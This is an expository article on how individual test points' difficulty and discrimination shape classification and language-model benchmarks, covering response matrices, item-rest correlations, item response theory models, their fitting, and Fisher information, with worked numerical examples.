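# How the difficulty and discrimination of individual test points shape classification benchmarks

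## What an accuracy score averages together

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into two classes, while an image classifier may choose among a thousand kinds of object. Developers train most classifiers with an algorithm that adjusts the program until it reproduces the known labels of many examples. They then run the classifier on a test set, a separate collection of labelled examples not used in training. Each labelled example in the test set is called a test point, and the classifier's accuracy is the share of test points for which its answer matches the label.

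A benchmark is a test set and scoring rules that many research groups share. A leaderboard publicly ranks classifiers by their scores on a benchmark. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a well-known benchmark for image classifiers.

Accuracy gives every test point the same weight, but test points differ in difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty ranges from points that every competitive classifier gets right to points that they all get wrong. Discrimination is how well success on a point distinguishes strong classifiers from weak ones. A point that every classifier gets right raises all their scores equally and doesn't affect their ranking.

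Multiple-choice question answering counts as classification for these purposes. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions across many subjects, a language model (a program that produces text) picks one option from a short list, and its choice is checked against an answer key. Option B can mean something different in each question, whereas the class "cat" means the same thing in every photograph, but this hardly matters for studying test points. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) points out that a question with several options still yields an answer that is either correct or incorrect.

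### The response matrix

Studying individual test points starts with a response matrix, a table with one row per classifier and one column per test point. Each cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The classifiers in the table are called the classifier pool. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a matrix of about 1.1 million cells, which held the answers of 91 language models to the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

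Every run of a benchmark produces a row of such a table. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), evaluators routinely discard the row once they have the average. The paper's public archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. Its coverage is uneven, with answers from between 11 and 252 models depending on the dataset.

A matrix small enough to check by hand shows what the average does. Four classifiers answer ten test points:

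| Classifier | Points 1–6 | Point 7 | Point 8 | Point 9 | Point 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| B | all 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| C | all 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| D | all 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Proportion correct | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | |

All four classifiers get points 1 to 6 right, so those points are trivial. All four get point 10 wrong, so it is impossible. Points 7, 8 and 9 are contested because at least one classifier gets each right and at least one gets it wrong. On the leaderboard, A scores 90% and D scores 60%. On the contested points alone, A scores 100% and D scores 0%, so the gap grows from 30 to 100 percentage points.

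The two gaps are linked by a simple identity. Trivial and impossible points add the same amount to everyone's score, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from another:

gap in accuracy = share of contested points × gap on the contested points

In the example, that is 0.3 × 100 = 30. The identity is exact for any two members of the pool, so trivial and impossible points always shrink the accuracy gap between them.

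The mix of contested points also affects the gaps between scores. Suppose the benchmark's builder replaces points 5 and 6 with two more like point 7, which only D gets wrong. A, B and C keep their scores, and D falls to 40%. The gap between C and D grows from 10 percentage points to 30, though no classifier has changed and A still leads B by 10.

The words "trivial" and "impossible" come from *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021). They trained thirteen image classifiers on ImageNet, varying the architecture, learning rate, random starting point and other settings. All thirteen were right on 48.2% of the 50,000 test images and all thirteen were wrong on 14.3%, which left 37.5% contested. Their accuracies ranged from 65.87% to 71.47%, a spread of 5.6 percentage points. By the identity above, this is a spread of about 15 percentage points on the contested images.

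So much agreement is unlikely to be chance. If the thirteen models had erred independently on equally hard images, each with the average accuracy of 69%, all of them would have been right on less than 1% of the images (0.69 to the thirteenth power). Meding and colleagues also found that label errors had only a minor influence on the impossible images.

For a more varied pool of eleven models, Meding and colleagues loosened the definitions, calling an image trivial if all models except one got it right and impossible if all except one got it wrong. This is reasonable with eleven models, because under the strict definitions one unusual model could reclassify many images. The worked example has only four models, so it needs the strict definitions. Under the looser ones, point 7 would become trivial, point 9 would become impossible, and only point 8 would remain contested.

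### Measuring easiness and discrimination by counting

The bottom row of the table shows proportion correct, the share of the pool that gets each test point right. This is the simplest measure of how easy a point is. It is a column average, just as accuracy is a row average. Educational testers often call it the "item difficulty index", which is confusing because a higher value means an easier question.

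The simplest measure of discrimination is the item-rest correlation. For one test point, this is the Pearson correlation, across the pool of classifiers, between each classifier's result on that point (1 if correct, 0 if not) and its total score on all the other points. A value near 1 means that classifiers that get the point right tend to do well on the others, while a negative value means that they tend to do worse on the others than classifiers that get it wrong.

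For point 7 the results of A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 1, 0, and their totals on the other nine points are 8, 7, 6, 6. The averages are 0.75 and 6.75. Multiplying each classifier's two deviations from those averages and adding up gives 0.75. The squared deviations sum to 0.75 for the results and 2.75 for the totals. The correlation is therefore

0.75 / √(0.75 × 2.75) ≈ 0.52

The same steps give 0.71 for point 8 and 0.52 for point 9.

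The total leaves out the point being examined because otherwise the correlation would be partly between the point and itself. *Part-whole inflation*, a page about the test-analysis program Lertap, says this effect may be noticeable in tests of about 30 questions or fewer and becomes minimal in long ones. In a ten-point test, leaving point 7 in the totals raises its correlation from 0.52 to 0.77. Test theorists worked on the problem long before anyone tested a neural network this way, for instance Henrysson (1963) in *Correction of item-total correlations in item analysis*.

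The item-rest correlation is undefined for trivial and impossible points. Every classifier has the same result on point 1, so every deviation from the average is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. An analyst should not record this as 0, because a correlation of 0 on a contested point means that success there has no linear relation to strength elsewhere, whereas a trivial point provides no evidence about discrimination within this pool.

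Proportion correct and item-rest correlation measure different things, as a small change to the matrix shows. Suppose that only D, the weakest classifier, gets point 9 right, and A now gets it wrong. The proportion correct is still 0.25, but the item-rest correlation falls from 0.52 to −0.87, which means that classifiers that do worse on the other points tend to do better on this one. On the leaderboard, A and B now tie at 80%, and C and D tie at 70%.

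Such points turn up in real benchmarks. In an analysis of 567 MMLU questions and 66 language models, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports one question with a correlation of 0.84 and others at or below roughly zero. On those others, some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse. An ambiguous question or a wrong answer key can produce that pattern, but a sound question may also show it if it draws on a skill the rest of the test barely touches.

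The numbers in the worked example are very unreliable as measurements. Changing two cells moved point 9 from 0.52 to −0.87, and a pool of four is too small to support any conclusion about a test point's discrimination.

A larger pool solves that problem, but these quantities still depend on both the test point and the pool. If a fifth classifier gets point 10 right, the point is no longer impossible, and adding a very bad classifier would make some of the trivial points contested. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that measures of this kind may change whenever the population of systems changes. For the same reason, comparing proportions correct from two different pools, such as models from 2023 on MMLU and models from 2024 on MMLU-Pro, doesn't show which benchmark is harder.

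### Saturation

Classifier pools mostly improve over time, and as they improve, contested points become trivial. If the next four classifiers all get points 1 to 8 right, two of them also get point 9, and all four miss point 10, the scores are 90%, 90%, 80% and 80%, and point 9 alone decides the ranking. If the label on point 10 is wrong, the leaders already have the highest score a competent classifier can get.

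In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only when its top scores are near the ceiling and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. If the top scores are statistically alike but still well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation, which a new kind of model may break. They concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, because reliable estimates of the noise and the ceiling are rarely available.

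Saturation is also different from matching human performance. Two models can both score above the average person while their scores still differ clearly, so the benchmark is still useful for comparing them. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark was a valid measure of the task to begin with, saturation means the task can count as solved. Saturation becomes a problem when people keep using the benchmark to choose between the top models.

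### From school tests to classifiers

The practice of examining questions one at a time comes from educational and psychological testing, where it is called item analysis (an item is a question). In 1925 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone took the answers of 2,764 children to the 65 questions of the Binet–Simon intelligence test and plotted, for each question, the proportion of correct answers against the children's age. He placed each question on a scale at the age where half the children answered it correctly. The questions were crowded together along some stretches of the scale and scarce along others, and researchers now make much the same complaint about benchmarks. Richardson's *The relation between the difficulty and the differential validity of a test* (1936) linked a question's difficulty directly to its greatest power to separate test-takers.

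Machine learning took up the subject late and at first considered only difficulty. In 2014 Smith and colleagues introduced "instance hardness", a measure of how hard a single example in a dataset is to classify. They ran a deliberately diverse set of classifiers on each example. In the simplest version, an example's hardness is the proportion of those classifiers that misclassify it.

In their 2016 conference paper *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues objected that an average of this sort leaves out which classifiers get an instance right. Suppose only 10% of classifiers do. They may have nothing in common, or they may be the most competent ones in the pool. Instance hardness is the same in both cases, but the instance helps identify the good classifiers only in the second. The two versions of point 9 differ in this way.

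To capture both properties, they turned to item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that jointly estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions. Prudêncio and colleagues had tried it on classifiers in 2015, in a preliminary study with a single technique. The test-takers were all random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and they differed only in their number of trees. The results were smooth and rather predictable, with ability increasing with the number of trees.

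In 2016, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave the approach a harder test. They ran 128 classifiers from 15 families, including decision trees, neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods, on one artificial dataset and eight real ones. They split each dataset into ten parts and tested the classifiers on each part after training them on the other nine, so no classifier answered a point it had trained on. Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues published a journal version, *Item response theory in AI*, in 2019. *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity* (Pereira, de Queiroz and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to choosing benchmark datasets.

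## Estimating difficulty and discrimination from many classifiers' answers

Proportion correct and item-rest correlation describe one test point at a time. Item response theory (IRT) models the whole response matrix at once with a formula for the probability that a given classifier gets a given point right. An analyst chooses a formula and then searches for the parameter values that make the observed answers most likely. Common formulas have one to four parameters for each test point.

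### The four logistic models

Each classifier has an ability, θ, and each test point has a difficulty, b. Both lie on one scale, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other. The usual formulas put this difference through the logistic function

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

which rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 when x is 0.

The one-parameter model, or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is

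P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

A classifier whose ability equals a test point's difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if its ability is one unit lower. The graph of this chance against ability is the test point's item characteristic curve. In the Rasch model, every curve has the same shape, and a harder point's curve lies further to the right.

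Truong and Koyejo (2025) explain in the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* why this model has devoted followers. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are e^(θ − b). When two classifiers answer the same point, b cancels from the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities and is the same for every point. Rasch's followers consider this a requirement for genuine measurement and would discard points that don't fit the model. Since the model gives every point the same slope, a benchmark builder who agreed would have to discard points that discriminate unusually well along with those that discriminate poorly.

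The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

The slope of the curve at θ = b is a/4, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^a. If a is zero, the curve is flat and every classifier has the same chance of answering correctly.

The three-parameter model adds guessing, c, as a floor:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

For a question with four options, a natural value of c is about 0.25. This floor changes the meaning of b. At θ = b the logistic part is still 0.5, so the chance of success is c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2, or 62.5% when c = 0.25. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly gives this chance as 0.5 even with guessing. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo correctly limit the value of 0.5 to the case where c is zero, and give the slope at b as a(1 − c)/4.

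The mistake matters when reading difficulties off a curve. When c is 0.25, the curve passes 50% at an ability 0.69/a below b, so a reader who takes that ability as the point's difficulty will underestimate it. When c is 0.5, as for a coin flip between two classes, the chance of a correct answer is 75% at b and stays above 50% at every finite ability.

The four-parameter model adds a ceiling, d:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

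In tests of people, a ceiling d below 1 allows for able candidates who make careless slips. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, apply it to benchmarks, where a low d means that even very strong classifiers keep disagreeing with the answer key. The key may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the point may be too hard for every model in the pool.

The table shows all four curves for a test point with b = 0. Where the model includes them, a is 1.5, c is 0.25 and d is 0.9.

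| Ability θ | One-parameter | Two-parameter | Three-parameter | Four-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

### Fitting the models

An analyst has only the response matrix and must estimate the abilities and the test-point parameters together. For any proposed set of values, the formula gives each cell of the matrix a probability. The product of these probabilities over all cells is the likelihood, which the analyst usually tries to maximize.

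Multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers is valid only if the answers are independent once ability, difficulty and the other parameters are fixed. Two near-copies of one model violate this condition, and the second adds almost no evidence. Land and Bikel chose their 114 language models so that the correlation between any two models' records of right and wrong answers was below 0.8.

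The classic way to search is an alternating procedure due to the statistician Allan Birnbaum:

1. Give every classifier a starting ability, for example its accuracy.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and find, for each test point separately, the parameters that make its column of answers most likely.
3. Hold the test points fixed and find, for each classifier separately, the ability that makes its row most likely.
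4. Put the abilities back on a standard scale and return to step 2, until the numbers stop changing.

Each search involves only a few numbers, so the procedure is practical. In the Rasch model, step 3 raises a classifier's ability if it got more points right than the formula predicts and lowers it if it got fewer. The procedure can still settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) warn of this for their own two-parameter version in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*.

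Step 4 is necessary because the answers do not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves θ − b, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving every a also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Without a fixed scale, the search can move among equally good solutions without ever settling on one. Analysts usually set the pool's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, though some fix the difficulty of a reference point instead. Under the usual choice, an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above this pool's average, so an ability of 1 from another fit may mean something different.

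Programs such as ltm, a package for the statistical language R, average over a normal distribution of abilities when they estimate each test point's difficulty and discrimination. Bayesian methods extend this idea to every unknown by giving each parameter a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing any answers. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method, repeatedly makes a small random change to the current values. It keeps every change that improves the combined fit to the answers and the prior, but only some of the changes that worsen it. After many steps, the values it has visited form a sample of the plausible solutions. Their average is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. Variational inference, a faster alternative to sampling, searches for the simple distributions, often separate normal curves, that come closest to the exact distribution of the parameters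 given the answers and the prior.

Neural fitting again produces a single best estimate of each parameter. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two small three-layer networks. One takes a classifier's identity, coded as a row of zeros with a single 1, and outputs θ. The other takes a test point's identity in the same form and outputs a, b, c and d. The five numbers then go into the four-parameter formula, and training adjusts both networks together so that the resulting probabilities match the observed answers. Because the second network receives only a point's identity, not its content, adding a test point requires retraining.

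Zhou and colleagues tested the neural method on answers held back from training. It predicted 80.0% of them correctly, against 72.1% for maximum likelihood, 70.7% for Markov chain Monte Carlo and 72.0% for variational inference. They also split the test set in two and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two parts agreed on the ranking of the models. The neural method scored 1.00 and maximum likelihood scored 0.97. The difference is small, because there were only twelve models, which make 66 pairs, and a τ of 0.97 means that the two parts disagreed on the order of one pair.

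### Many test points and few classifiers

Educational testers typically have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions. Benchmarks have few classifiers and many test points, which makes each point's difficulty and discrimination hard to estimate. Take the four-classifier matrix from the first section. Scaling the four accuracies to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives abilities of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A and B got point 8 right, while C and D got it wrong. With difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1, the likelihood of those four answers is 0.23. It rises to 0.81 with a = 5 and to above 0.999 with a = 20. The likelihood keeps rising as a grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of a is infinite. Every classifier got the six trivial points right, so their likelihood keeps rising as b falls towards minus infinity.

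Adding test points would not improve the estimates of difficulty and discrimination, because each new point adds its own parameters to estimate. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the test-point parameters shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of classifiers, so halving it takes four times as many classifiers. The error in a classifier's ability shrank in the same way with the number of test points. A benchmark with 10,000 questions and 50 models may therefore give good estimates of the models' abilities but poor estimates of the questions' parameters. Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 test points from at most twelve answers per point.

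A low discrimination also makes the difficulty unstable. Takayama and Shimizu write the expression inside the logistic function as slope × θ + intercept, so the difficulty b equals −intercept/slope. If the intercept is 0.5, a slope of 0.1 gives b = −5, a slope of 0.05 gives b = −10, and a slope of −0.05 gives b = +10. The three curves are similar over the range of θ where the classifiers lie, yet the difficulties range from extremely easy to extremely hard.

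Software also limits these estimates. Cardoso and colleagues capped each test set at 500 points because the fitting programs may fail to converge or get stuck at a poor solution when there are too many points. They recommend staying under 1,000, but ltm could not fit one of their datasets that had fewer than 500. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four fitting methods across 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable rankings and test-point estimates when the pool was small or its abilities were far from normally distributed.

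Land and Bikel simplify the problem by estimating the classifiers' abilities before fitting individual test points. They started with 20,986 points and removed those on which all the text-generating models gave the same answer, plus a few with tied or invalid answers, which left 19,164. They estimated the abilities from the 16,300 points with an item-rest correlation above 0.2, using one value of a for each subset of the data and fixing c at the level of chance. They then held the abilities constant and fit all four parameters to each point separately, with b limited to between −2 and 2 and a to between 1/15 and 15. These limits keep the estimates finite, but a reported difficulty of exactly 2 then means 2 or more.

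### A worked example with five test points

Cardoso and colleagues illustrate the method with five respondents and five test points. Their published parameters are:

| Test point | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.199 | −0.899 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 1.319 | 0.255 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0.760 | −1.054 | 0.241 |
| 4 | 1.462 | −0.809 | 0.274 |
| 5 | 1.552 | −0.156 | 0.275 |

Respondents 1, 3 and 4 each got three of the five points right, an accuracy of 60%. Respondent 1 solved points 1, 4 and 5, respondent 3 solved 1, 2 and 4, and respondent 4 solved 3, 4 and 5.

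The Rasch model leaves them tied as well. Truong and Koyejo prove that, in this model, the number of correct answers holds all the information about ability, so it makes no difference which points a respondent solved. The two-parameter model breaks the tie, and its likelihood shows how. Write u for the answer to a test point, 1 if correct and 0 if not. For one respondent the likelihood is

e^(θ × sum of a·u) × e^(−sum of a·b·u) / product of (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

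with the sums and the product running over the test points. Only the first factor contains both θ and the answers. The second contains no θ, and the product is the same for everyone who took the test. The best estimate of θ therefore depends on the answers only through the sum of a over the points answered correctly.

This sum is 1.199 + 1.462 + 1.552 = 4.21 for respondent 1, 3.98 for respondent 3 and 3.77 for respondent 4. Respondent 3 solved the hardest point but comes second, because in this model solving a harder point earns no extra credit by itself. The model uses the difficulties only to convert the sum into an ability, and this conversion is the same for all three.

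The effect also appears in real data. Takayama and Shimizu plotted abilities against average scores on MMLU's questions about high school government and politics, and the points fell into separate curved bands. Models derived from Mistral's models mostly lay on the upper band, with higher abilities than other models with similar averages. Weighting the average by each question's discrimination, a, nearly merged the bands. They point out that the formula makes this happen, so the merging is not evidence that the model families are alike. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that IRT ability and accuracy rest on different definitions of capability, and that evaluators should say which one they mean.

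Guessing changes the arithmetic. In the three-parameter model, a correct answer earns a credit of

a × σ(a(θ − b)) / P(correct)

If a respondent either knows the answer or guesses with success rate c, the fraction is the probability that a correct answer came from knowledge. It is smaller for harder points, where a weak respondent's correct answer is more likely to be a lucky guess. So if two points have equal a and c, a correct answer on the harder one earns less credit.

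At an ability of −0.46, which is the estimate for respondent 3, the credit for point 2 falls from 1.32 to 0.79 and the credit for point 5 falls from 1.55 to 1.08. The advantage of point 5 over point 2 grows from 0.23 to 0.29. Solving both models with the published parameters gives:

| Respondent | Sum of a | Two-parameter ability (c set to 0) | Three-parameter ability | Published true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
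| 1 | 4.21 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 3.457 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 0.01 | −0.46 | 3.169 |
| 4 | 3.77 | −0.10 | −0.56 | 3.063 |

The true score is the number of correct answers the model predicts, which is the sum, over all test points, of the chance of success at the respondent's estimated ability. Adding up the five chances at the abilities estimated by the three-parameter model reproduces the published figures. In the Rasch model, the sum would be exactly 3 for each of these respondents. With guessing, the lowest possible true score on this test is 1.29, the sum of the five values of c, even for a respondent who gets everything wrong.

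Cardoso and colleagues instead attribute the ranking to a principle of consistent order, under which anyone who can solve a point should also solve every easier one. They argue that respondent 3 loses credit for solving the hardest point while missing the easiest. But respondent 1 also missed the easiest point, and respondent 4, the only one of the three who solved it, comes last. Respondents 1 and 3 differ only in that respondent 1 solved point 5 and missed point 2, while respondent 3 did the reverse. Most of the gap between them comes from point 5's higher discrimination. The principle does capture something about guessing, since an isolated success on a hard point looks more like luck, but this explains less of the gap.

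In practice, these results would not justify choosing respondent 1 over the other two. With only five test points, the standard error of each ability estimate is about 1, several times the differences in the table.

### Negative discrimination and artificial classifiers

When a is negative, the item characteristic curve falls as ability rises, so stronger classifiers are less likely to be right than weaker ones. In the two-parameter model, a correct answer to such a point reduces the sum of a over the points a classifier gets right, which lowers the classifier's estimated ability. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo say that a well-chosen set of problems should contain no such points, and Cardoso and colleagues report that testers usually discard them. Negative values may come from wrong answer keys or unusual skills, as with negative item-rest correlations, and Cardoso and colleagues also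 suspect noise or outliers in the data.

Takayama and Shimizu restrict a to positive values in their main model, which hides falling curves because the fitted curve can at best be nearly flat. Land and Bikel also keep a positive, but they allow the ceiling d to drop below the floor c, which makes the curve fall.

Artificial classifiers, which need no training, are a useful check on real ones. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues introduced them in a 2016 study, and Cardoso and colleagues use seven: one that is always right, one that is always wrong, one that always picks the most common class, one that always picks the rarest, and three that answer at random. A real classifier whose ability is no higher than that of the random ones has learned nothing useful. One whose ability is level with that of the classifier that always picks the most common class may have learned only which class is common.

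Including the always-right and always-wrong classifiers can also steady the fit, because every test point then has at least one correct and one wrong answer. If the analyst also uses a prior for ability, the difficulty estimates are less likely to diverge. However, the two extreme classifiers widen the pool's spread of ability, which distorts the scale and compresses the differences between the real classifiers. Zhou and colleagues got some of the same benefit from real models by adding four relatively weak ones to their eight strong ones. They reasoned that with strong models alone, most points would be too easy to show any difference in discrimination.

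The always-right and always-wrong classifiers can also show when a scale has gone wrong. In the ilpd dataset, which has 583 medical records, 416 of them from liver patients, the average discrimination was −1.81, and the always-wrong classifier got a higher true score than the always-right one. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that class imbalance may be a cause. The scale may also have been reversed. Changing the sign of every θ, a and b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a program that doesn't fix the scale's direction may put the weakest classifiers at the top.

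When Cardoso and colleagues removed the points with negative discrimination, the always-right classifier came first and the always-wrong one last. The always-right classifier must come first whenever every remaining discrimination a is positive, because it then has the largest possible sum. The result therefore does not show that the removed points were faulty.

### The customary cut-offs

To describe whole datasets, researchers often count the test points whose parameters exceed fixed limits. Following earlier work, Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2021) call a test point difficult if b is above 1, very discriminating if a is above 0.75, and easy to guess if c is above 0.2. Their software uses these limits by default, but users can change them.

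The limit on b, like proportion correct, depends on which classifiers are in the pool. If the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the limit selects points whose difficulty is more than one standard deviation above the average classifier's ability. Adding stronger classifiers can therefore move a point below the limit.

The limit on the discrimination a is not very demanding. At a = 0.75 and with no guessing, the chance of success rises from 32% for a classifier one unit below the difficulty to 68% for one a unit above it. The limit's value also depends on notation. Takayama and Shimizu multiply a by 1.702 inside their formula, so an a of 0.75 in their paper corresponds to 1.28 in the formulas used here.

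How to interpret the 0.2 limit on c depends on the number of classes. Random guessing has an accuracy of 0.5 with two classes and 0.25 with four, so ordinary points in either case may exceed the limit. With ten classes, random guessing has an accuracy of 0.1, so a c above 0.2 is worth a closer look. In the five-point example, every point passes the limits for discrimination and guessing, and none counts as difficult.

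### Classifiers that have answered different points

When all classifiers answer the same points, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as accuracy does, and the two-parameter model differs only in weighting some points more than others. IRT is more useful when classifiers have answered different points, because differences in accuracy can then reflect the difficulty of the points as well as the strength of the classifiers.

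Suppose classifier X answers only points with difficulty b = −1 and gets 70% right, while Y answers only points with b = 1 and gets 50% right. In the Rasch model, X's ability is −1 + ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ −0.15 and Y's is 1, so Y is stronger despite its lower accuracy. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends IRT to AI evaluators partly because it allows direct comparison between systems that took different tests.

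To compare classifiers tested on two different sets, either some classifiers must have answered both sets or the sets must share some points. Without either link, adding 3 to every ability and difficulty for one set and its classifiers would leave every probability unchanged, so the answers would contain no evidence about which group of classifiers is stronger.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares simple averages with a two-parameter fit when answers are missing and test points differ in difficulty. The averages became less reliable as these problems grew, while the fit recovered the systems' true order much better. But outside language tasks, the simulated answers came from the two-parameter model, which favours the fit, and there were only 8 to 12 systems and 4 to 8 test points. Real classifiers may not follow the model so closely.

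Takayama and Shimizu tried this kind of linking on real leaderboards. They put 6,544 entries from two collections of MMLU results on a common scale for each subject. Twenty-two models appeared in both collections and answered the same questions in each. Their estimated abilities should have been the same in both, but the second collection tended to give higher values. Much of the gap arose because the first collection recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, while the second recorded only whether its answer was right.

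## The mathematics of which test points separate which classifiers

An item characteristic curve helps compare classifiers only where it rises. Where it is flat, two classifiers of different ability are equally likely to answer correctly, so their answers give no evidence about which is stronger. Fisher information measures how much evidence a test point gives at each level of ability.

### Information

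Take one classifier and one test point with known parameters. With u again standing for the answer (1 or 0), the logarithm of the likelihood is u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P). In the two-parameter model the curve has slope aP(1 − P), and differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to θ leaves

a(u − P)

This is the pull of the answer on the ability estimate. A correct answer pulls the estimate up by a(1 − P), and a wrong answer pulls it down by aP. At the classifier's true ability the pulls average zero. The information is the average squared pull:

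I = P × a²(1 − P)² + (1 − P) × a²P² = a²P(1 − P)

When a classifier is almost sure to get a point right, its answer usually barely changes the estimate of its ability. With discrimination a = 1, a point's information is 0.25 when ability equals difficulty, but 0.018 when ability is 4 units higher and the classifier is right 98% of the time. About fourteen such easy points provide as much information as one point whose difficulty matches the classifier's ability.

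A point's information at its own difficulty is proportional to the square of its discrimination a, so a point with a = 2 is four times as informative there as one with a = 1. But information also falls faster away from the difficulty when a is larger. The two points are equally informative 1.66 units from the difficulty, and at 2 units the point with a = 2 has information of 0.07, compared with 0.105 for the point with a = 1. The area under a point's information curve is exactly a, so doubling the discrimination doubles the total information and concentrates it in a narrower range of abilities.

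For any curve, the information is the squared slope divided by P(1 − P). The three-parameter curve has slope a(P − c)(1 − P)/(1 − c), which gives

I = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

The four-parameter formula that Zhou and colleagues use reduces to this when the ceiling d is 1. At θ = b it simplifies to (a²/4)(1 − c)/(1 + c). Guessing among four options cuts the value there from 0.25 to 0.15, and a two-class problem with c = 0.5 cuts it to 0.083. The loss is worse for weak classifiers, because most of their correct answers are luck:

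| Ability minus difficulty | a = 1, c = 0 | a = 2, c = 0 | a = 1, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

According to Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, a test point works best where ability equals its difficulty b, which is where the slope is steepest. With guessing, the slope is still steepest at b, but the information peaks at a slightly higher ability, b + 0.31/a when c is 0.25.

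If answers are independent once ability is fixed, the information of a whole test is the sum of the information of its points, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of that sum. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, notes that this seems odd at first, because the formula predicts the precision at every ability before anyone has taken the test. If n points all have discrimination a = 1 and difficulty equal to the classifier's ability, the variance of the estimate is 4/n. This is the best case that *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) derives for adaptive tests in the Rasch model.

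The standard error of a classifier's estimated ability is 0.2 with 100 test points whose difficulty matches that ability, and 0.75 with 100 points that are 4 units easier. To separate two classifiers whose abilities differ by 0.2, with that difference equal to two standard errors, an evaluator needs about 800 matched points or about 11,300 of the easier ones.

The best points for one classifier can thus be nearly useless for another. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a language model whose ability rises steadily from −7 to +7 during training, and at each step computed the information of every point in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark of commonsense reasoning. The most informative points were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. This is why adaptive tests choose points to suit the ability estimated so far.

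Even at a single ability level, a few points can supply most of the information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to benchmarks that record whether a language model responds safely, and computed each point's information at the median model's ability. On three of them (AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio), the vast majority of points gave little information, and a small group with high discrimination supplied most of the total. On a fourth, SimpleSafety, information was spread more evenly.

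Benchmarks may lack points difficult enough to separate the strongest models. In the eleven language benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed, the hardest points rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the top models had abilities well above 3.0. When a model's ability is 2 units above a point's difficulty, the point provides 42% of its peak information if a = 1 and only 7% if a = 2. The analysis used twelve models, which are too few to estimate the difficulties precisely, but a gap of two units is large.

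### The test characteristic curve

The test characteristic curve shows the expected score (called the true score in the previous section) at every ability. Partchev's example has five Rasch points with difficulties of −2.2, −1.5, 0, 1 and 2. Its expected score rises from 0.565 at an ability of −3 to 4.548 at an ability of 3. Dividing the expected score by the number of points gives the expected accuracy.

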